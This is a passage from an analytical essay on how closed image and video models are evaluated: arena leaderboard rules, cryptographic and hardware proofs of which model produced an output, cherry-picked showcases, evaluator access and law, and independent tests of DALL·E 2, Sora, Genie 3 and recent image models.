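Singh and colleagues wanted the arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three versions per company at a time. The operator, now called Arena, has adopted neither proposal. Its policy of April 30, 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, subject to capacity. Arena sends developers the results privately, and they can withdraw an unreleased version partway through its test, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

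Other rules have become stricter. If Arena collected votes on a model before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. A developer that gives the arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the tested and released models differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. That rule addresses what happened with Llama 4, but readers still can't find out whether a top score belongs to the only version a developer tested or the best of thirty.

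The policy is written for language models and has no separate rules for images. gpt-image-2 ranked first in the Image Arena within hours of its release, so most of the votes behind that score must have been cast before the release. Readers should wait a few weeks for a launch-day score to settle, even if the site doesn't mark it as preliminary.

### Proving which model produced a picture

Written confirmation that two models are identical is only a promise, but cryptography can replace it with something outsiders can check. The developer first publishes a commitment, a small file computed from the model's weights. The file doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later claim that it was computed from different weights. With each output, the developer supplies a proof that the committed model produced it from the stated input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights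 or running the model.

The proof covers the exact output, so it would expose a developer who retouched a picture. It would also expose one who swapped the model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on the nonprofit FAR.AI's site, singles out proving which version of a model is running as both feasible and useful, because an auditor's results may no longer hold once the developer has modified the model.

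Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best methods for language models at thousands of times the cost of simply running the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a prototype called FlashProve that is much faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported its costs on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

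| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes |
| Producing the proofs | 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary use |
| Size of one proof, for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds |

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the prototype's paper, formally verified protocol and running code all describe the same system. These figures are all for a language model, and a diffusion model's overhead could be quite different because it processes the whole picture at every step.

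If the overhead carried over, a picture that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generates in 1.75 seconds would take two to three minutes with a proof. That would be too slow for a service with millions of users, but it would hardly matter for a showcase. A developer could generate and prove one picture for each of DrawBench's roughly 200 prompts in seven to nine hours on a single chip.

Some methods need less computation than full cryptographic proofs, but they have weaker guarantees or awkward requirements. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs, which can detect unauthorised changes to the model. The checker has to run the same model to compare fingerprints, so the method suits downloadable models that somebody else is hosting. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the weights to a trusted third party.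 Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also look for a lighter alternative in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, because they consider full proofs too computationally demanding for the provider.

Trusted hardware avoids most of the overhead. A chip with a secret key built in by its manufacturer signs a statement of which software and weights the machine has loaded, then runs the model more or less normally. Anthropic has described a system of this kind, intended mainly to protect customers' data and its own weights. The technique is available today, but *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an overview by the software company noze, notes that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable when the threat is a remote hacker, but it is more serious when the suspect is the developer, who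 may well own the building where the chips are kept.

### Why a proof doesn't reveal the discarded pictures

A proof of origin establishes that a particular model produced a particular picture from a given prompt and seed. It does not show how often the model produces pictures of that quality. A developer could generate 512 pictures, discard 511 and publish the remaining one with its proof, so every picture in a cherry-picked showcase could have a valid proof.

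To support a rate claim, someone other than the developer has to fix the prompts and seeds before the model runs. Otherwise the developer could try thousands of seeds in private and then commit to the ones that worked. The developer should first publish its commitment to the weights, so that it can't train on the prompts. An outsider then announces the prompts, and the seeds come from a source that nobody controls, such as a public lottery draw on a date agreed beforehand. The developer must deliver one picture and one proof for every prompt and seed on the list. If it delivers 97 out of 100, everyone can see that three are missing and count them as failures.

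Two loopholes remain. A developer could publish commitments to ten versions of a model and, after seeing the results, mention only the best, as companies did in the arena. Naming a single commitment before the draw prevents this. The committed program may also include a reranker that generates 16 pictures and returns one. This is fair if customers get the same program, which they can check by asking for proofs against the same commitment.

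Image-model developers can do most of this without new cryptography. An honest company would rule out ordinary cherry-picking by publishing the prompts, the externally drawn seeds and all the resulting pictures. Cryptographic proofs matter only if the company might lie about having followed the list of prompts and seeds.

### Arguments over access, and what the law requires

Most researchers who study closed models have no contract or proofs to rely on and work through ordinary accounts. A company can suspend these accounts for breaking its terms of use, which tests of whether a filter stops forbidden pictures usually do. Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that developers should welcome reports of flaws, as some software companies do for security flaws. They proposed standard flaw reports and a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in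 good faith under published rules. The case for these measures is strongest for image models' worst faults. A company's chosen testers may overlook the same faults as the company, and an outsider who finds a new fault should be able to report it without losing an account.

In July 2026, METR set out the questions that outside investigators should answer after an AI agent has acted against its users' intentions, and the access they might need to answer them.

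*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues instead that giving a few trusted evaluators access isn't enough. Auditors can verify a claim only if there is a standard way to state and measure it, and there isn't one yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra thinks such standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments, so the evidence itself should be public. METR's redacted assessment, published six weeks later, illustrates the concern. Image quality is an easier case because people already know how to count the apples in a picture, and an evaluator's success rate would be informative even if the pictures were withheld. Still, readers could argue about Alexander's foxes and farmers only because they could see the pictures.

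Developers have two main objections. Anthropic argues that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore prefers to show a few evaluators a great deal and let them publish their conclusions. The other objection, that evaluators may leak what they see, has some basis. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information but described both incidents as near misses.

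Both objections are about internal data and weights, so they are weak reasons to stop an outsider from submitting 200 prompts and publishing all the pictures. The risk of misuse is a stronger reason, because some of the pictures might be harmful, but the evaluator could withhold those and report how many there were.

The law mostly lets developers decide whether to give outside evaluators access. In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not legally binding. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers of the most powerful models to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a company can comply by disclosing that none were.

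Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its 2025 guidelines indicate that text-to-image and text-to-video models can count as general-purpose if their training took enough computing, so this power can extend to closed image models. The power belongs to the regulator, and it doesn't entitle researchers or journalists to test a model themselves.

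## Comparing past showcases with the models after release

Once a closed model goes on sale, anyone with an account can check whether its showcase was representative. DALL·E 2 and Sora were both much less reliable than their showcases made them look. Some feats from early showcases have since become routine, but mostly in later models.

### How to check a showcase

A tester first needs to check whether the released model is the one in the showcase. If it isn't, a poor result may come from the change of model rather than from the showcase having included only the best images. The test would still be useful to customers, since the released model is the one they use.

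The tester next runs every showcase prompt a fixed number of times, such as ten, and judges all the pictures by the same rules as in a proxy test. The tester also needs an equal number of new prompts of similar difficulty, to find out whether the developer picked prompts that suit its model. For "A panda making latte art", a new prompt might be "An otter icing a wedding cake". The tester can check that the two sets are equally hard by running both on another company's model, since nobody chose the showcase prompts to suit that model.

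Suppose 60 percent of the released model's samples satisfy the showcase prompts and 35 percent satisfy the new ones. Every picture in the showcase was good, so the fall from 100 to 60 percent measures the effect of picking samples, and the fall from 60 to 35 percent measures the effect of picking prompts. With only 20 prompts in each set, the 25-point gap between them is a rough estimate. If success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 35 points, a gap of less than about 22 points could be due to chance. The gap could also arise because the developer has trained on the showcase prompts since the launch.

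The independent tests described below mostly used their own prompts, so they measure how reliable the released models were but can't separate the two kinds of selection.

### DALL·E 2 in its users' hands

In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, the April 2022 request thread, the host often needed a few prompts, at ten pictures each, to find something "awesome". Three prompts would mean one such picture in 30, or about 3 percent, but "awesome" is a higher standard than "correct". The host's first request, for puppies, produced recognisable goldendoodles straight away, though their front legs were too long.

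Several kinds of prompt failed more seriously. DALL·E 2 got the poker players' faces wrong, and it got hands wrong even when no faces were visible. It also got playing cards wrong, though dice were easier. All the writing was bad, including a slogan that read "Stlalm Anit". When a reader asked for a cat looking into a mirror and seeing a different animal, the model kept drawing ordinary reflections. The host got a sensible picture only after erasing the cat in the mirror and asking for a dog there.

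Animals, familiar subjects and artistic styles worked much better. The results also depended on word order, and moving "surrealistic" within a prompt about puppies changed the pictures considerably. The host suspected that OpenAI had removed many pictures of people from the training data for safety, which would explain the poor results for the poker players but not for the cards.

This is one person's account, written a day after getting access, and the host didn't count attempts systematically. But the weaknesses with reflections and unusual combinations fit the results of the fourteen-prompt test by Marcus, Davis and Aaronson.

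Broad independent testing started in 2023 with HEIM, in which Lee and colleagues tested 26 models. By their count, earlier work had covered only 11 percent of the possible combinations of model and aspect. At least five people rated each picture in the human evaluations, and the team published the pictures with the ratings.

DALL·E 2 ranked first for matching the prompt, averaging 4.44 out of 5 on everyday captions. It also had the best record for photorealism, but no model averaged more than 3 out of 5, while real photographs averaged 4.48. On PaintSkills, which uses an object detector to check for the right objects, numbers and positions, DALL·E 2 also scored highest but was right only 47.2 percent of the time. Translating captions into Spanish lowered its matching score by 0.16 points, and translating them into Hindi lowered it by 2.64.

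OpenAI's showcase was therefore a reasonable guide to DALL·E 2's rank among the models people could use, but a poor one to how often it would get a picture right. HEIM tested the service more than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI had changed it by then, so the scores may not reflect the version the first users had.

### Sora after release

In February 2024 OpenAI promoted video models like Sora as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The published clips gave this claim some support, since the geometry study by Li and colleagues found that the shapes in still scenes stayed fairly consistent as the camera moved. In December subscribers got Sora Turbo, a faster version of the model.

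Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PhyWorldBench*, tested Sora Turbo and eleven other models on 1,050 prompts about physical events. The prompts covered 50 topics, with seven scenes per topic and three wordings per scene. Each model made one video per prompt, so nobody could pick the best. Human raters then decided whether the video showed the right objects and event, and whether it showed all the physical effects on a list written for that prompt. These are the results for the five commercial models:

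| Model | Matched the prompt | Correct physics | Both | Share of matching videos with correct physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 2.0 | 52.1% | 31.4% | 26.2% | 50% |
| Sora Turbo | 38.4% | 26.1% | 20.8% | 54% |
| Kling 1.6 | 35.7% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 53% |
| Luma | 38.5% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 48% |
| Runway Gen-3 | 28.0% | 18.3% | 13.0% | 46% |

Sora Turbo ranked second of the twelve models but satisfied only about one prompt in five. The last column, calculated from the published scores, suggests that Sora scored lower than Pika because it more often failed to show the requested event, not because its physics was worse when it did show the event.

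A 20.8 percent success rate is enough to fill a showcase. If all the prompts were equally hard, a developer generating ten clips for each would get at least one good clip for about 90 percent of them. Typical showcase prompts are easier than these, which Gu and colleagues wrote to test physics. Far less can go wrong in a drone shot of a coastline than in a collision.

The models were particularly bad at sudden changes. In a separate test with 20 pairs of prompts, the twelve models succeeded 22.1 percent of the time when something had to break or change abruptly, and 42.1 percent of the time on softened versions of the same prompts. In one video, a glass fell off a table and stayed whole. Prompts that asked for impossible physics were harder still. Sora Turbo satisfied 3.9 percent of these, and models often generated a normal scene instead, such as wine sitting still in a glass when the prompt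 asked for reversed gravity.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, used real footage instead of prompts alone. They filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. They gave Sora a written description and a single frame from just before the outcome, and had it generate the next five seconds. Software then compared the result with the real footage on four measures. One divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. The others take account of timing, the amount of movement and the colour of each pixel. They combined the four measures into a score on which a second real recording of the same event gets 100.

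Sora scored 10.0, the lowest of eight systems. Google's VideoPoet scored the highest, 29.5, but that version received up to three seconds of footage. When VideoPoet received only a single frame, as Sora did, it scored 20.3.

This score probably makes Sora's physics look worse than it was. Sora often cut to a new shot even when told to keep the camera still, and after a cut almost every pixel differs from the real footage. On the measure based only on where movement happened, Sora scored 0.138, about the same as Pika 1.0 (0.140) and single-frame VideoPoet (0.141). Motamed and colleagues expected Sora's overall score to improve substantially if a future version followed the camera instruction. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, but they published their code and footage.

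The same study found that Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, picked the generated video from each pair, it was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 74.8 percent of the time for the next best model, Runway's Gen-3. The showcase was therefore a good guide to how Sora's videos would look, but a much worse guide to whether events in them would unfold correctly.

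A smaller test, *Video-Bench* (2025), compared Sora with Gen-3 and CogVideoX on 25 randomly chosen prompts. Sora came first on five of nine measures, even though its clips were only five seconds long. The paper contradicts itself on how well Sora matched the prompts. It reports in one sentence that Sora equalled or beat its rivals at this, and in another that matching prompts was an exception to Sora's lead.

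None of these tests shows how the February model would have performed. Sora Turbo may have traded some quality for speed, which would explain part of the gap between the showcase and the product. Only OpenAI could run the two versions side by side. In 2025 OpenAI described the February model more modestly than it had at launch, calling it "the GPT‑1 moment for video", a comparison with its first, primitive language model.

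OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Sora used too much computing power. The company has since planned to bring it back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

Other developers' video models still make physical mistakes. For *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined videos that five leading models generated to recreate real physical processes, and found at least one error in 83.3 percent of third-person videos and 93.5 percent of first-person videos. Under this strict standard, a single odd shadow could count against an otherwise good clip, so the figures can't be compared directly with Sora Turbo's 20.8 percent.

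### Genie 3 from preview to subscription

Google's world model Genie 3 went from an invited preview to a paid product in about six months. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reported the August 2025 claims that Genie 3's memory of places lasted longer than Genie 2's roughly ten seconds, and that users could change the weather or add objects by typing. Google had opened it to subscribers by January 30, 2026, when Heise's *Project Genie* covered the release. Gizmodo gave the price as $250 a month, for users in the United States.

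According to Google's *Project Genie*, the released version lacked some features Google had announced, including typed events that change the world, and limited each world to 60 seconds. Google also warned that worlds might not follow the prompt or real physics and that characters could be hard to control.

Genie 3 had no programming interface, which makes large tests laborious, so *WBench* (2026), an outside test, used an AI agent to operate the web page. The agent filled in the prompt, uploaded a starting picture, held down each movement key for five seconds and downloaded the video.

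*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Project Genie with simulations built in the Unity game engine, using the same controls for both. In two of three scenes, movement in Genie's video matched the commanded direction almost perfectly, with average scores of 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1. In the third, where the user steers a ball around obstacles, the average was −0.33, meaning the movement tended to go the wrong way. Some of the researchers work at Unity, which has an interest in showing that simulators are still needed.

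Genie did worse on the dominoes, where a ball had to roll, hit the first piece, knock it over and set off the rest. According to the vision-language model used as a judge, Genie got the whole sequence right in three of 15 runs (95 percent confidence interval: about 4 to 48 percent). The judge isn't perfect either, since the reported significance test is consistent with a score of 13 out of 15 for the Unity simulations, which should all have been correct. Even so, the difference between three and 13 is too large to be explained by chance.

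Memory is harder to assess. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten models, including Genie 3, by steering them through generated worlds for 10 to 60 seconds. Memory deteriorated more than anything else in longer sessions, and most models redrew places differently when the user came back. These results describe the models as a group, and some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes a competing model. Most tests also stop at about a minute, as *LongWM-Bench* (2026) points out, so they don't show what happens after that.

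On this evidence, Google's claim that users could move around in a generated world proved fairly accurate after release, but the physics was unreliable, as Google had warned. These results are for Genie 3, and Google has since released Genie 4.

### What image models now do well, and where they fail

Still images have improved much more clearly. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a demanding test called T2I-CoReBench and ran it on 38 models, including ten closed commercial ones. Its 1,080 prompts average 170 tokens. A third state outright what the picture should contain, such as some 25 objects in one scene or 15 separate pieces of text. The rest require the model to work something out. For example, if the prompt describes a fist squeezing a ripe tomato, the picture should show juice bursting out.

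Each prompt comes with a checklist of about 12 yes-or-no questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, answers them from the picture, and the score is the percentage of items that the picture satisfies.

| Model | Stated content | Text (part of stated content) | Implied content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 89.7 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 85.5 | 94.7 | 74.6 | 78.2 |
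| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 88.3 | 96.2 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra (Google) | 82.4 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 76.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (downloadable) | 41.5 | 15.6 | 35.9 | 37.8 |

The results for text are the most striking. DALL·E 2 produced gibberish text in 2022, and even Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, got less than a sixth of the text items right. The best closed models now get nearly all of them right in pictures with many pieces of text.

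The models do less well when they have to infer what happened before or after the scene described. Nano Banana Pro scored 76.7 for working backwards from clues to an earlier state, while GPT-Image-1.5 scored 59.0 and Seedream 4.5 scored 50.9. Nano Banana Pro's lowest score, 73.6, was for showing the results of an action. Crowded scenes still cause mistakes, and Nano Banana Pro scored 83.4 when a prompt specified about 15 relations between things.

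Some of these failures occur because the model misinterprets the prompt rather than because it can't draw the content. When the team had OpenAI's o3, a language model, spell out the implied content first, scores on the implied-content prompts rose from 69.0 to 79.9 for GPT-Image, an earlier OpenAI model, and from 49.3 to 72.7 for the open model Qwen-Image. Rewriting the prompts did not fix every failure. One prompt called for cars with square wheels, and the wheels still came out round even though o3's rewrite explicitly specified square ones.

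These scores are success rates for individual items, not whole pictures. If a model gets each item right 89.7 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, only about 27 percent of pictures with 12 items will be flawless. The same calculation for text, at 98.1 percent, gives about 79 percent. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder prompts, which would raise the share of flawless pictures. Getting every detail of a crowded scene right will probably still take several tries, but getting a poster with a correctly spelled title usually won't.

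The choice of judge is another reason for caution, since Google made both the judge, Gemini, and the top-ranked model. The team chose Gemini for its agreement with human judgments and also publishes scores from other judges on its online leaderboard.

The newest models in these results date from around the end of 2025. OpenAI has since released gpt-image-2, Images 2.5 and Images 2.6, so the best models today are probably better than those in the table. Google's first Nano Banana scored 75.9 overall, and its successor scored nine points higher.

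### Were the showcases misleading or just early?

Strong evidence suggests that showcases made models look more reliable than they were. DALL·E 2's users looked through dozens of pictures to find an impressive one, and Sora Turbo failed about four physics prompts in five. The developers could fairly reply that they had not promised a success rate, and that the harshest tests used prompts designed to be difficult. But a visitor who saw only good clips could not have guessed that the failure rate was anywhere near this high.

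A showcase can also be read as an early look at what will soon be ordinary. Google's 2022 page for Imagen included sprouts spelling out the model's name when DALL·E 2 could hardly write a word, and customers can now expect correct lettering. In 2025, GPT-4o easily handled Alexander's five prompts, which DALL·E 2 had failed in 2022. Anyone who dismissed the early pictures as lucky samples would have badly underestimated how much the released models would improve.

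Both readings can be right, because the first is about the model in the showcase and the second is about its successors. A designer who paid for DALL·E 2 in 2022 got no benefit from the lettering that models could produce in 2025. The second reading fits still images much better than video, where physical errors were still common two years after Sora's showcase. It may also partly reflect selective memory, since people remember the feats that became routine and forget the others.

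A fairer test would include every picture in a showcase. Anyone could run the captions of Google's dozen Imagen pictures ten times each on a current model and count the successes. This would take only 120 pictures, plus another 120 for new prompts of similar difficulty in case developers have trained on the old ones. The result would show how many of that showcase's feats have become routine, including those people rarely mention now.

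Comparing the showcase with a released model wouldn't show how reliable Imagen was in 2022, because Google never released that version to the public and the Imagen 4 models in T2I-CoReBench are much later products. Even when a model is on sale, its terms of use can prohibit benchmarking. Motamed and colleagues left out Luma's video model for this reason, although Gu and colleagues tested a Luma model anyway.
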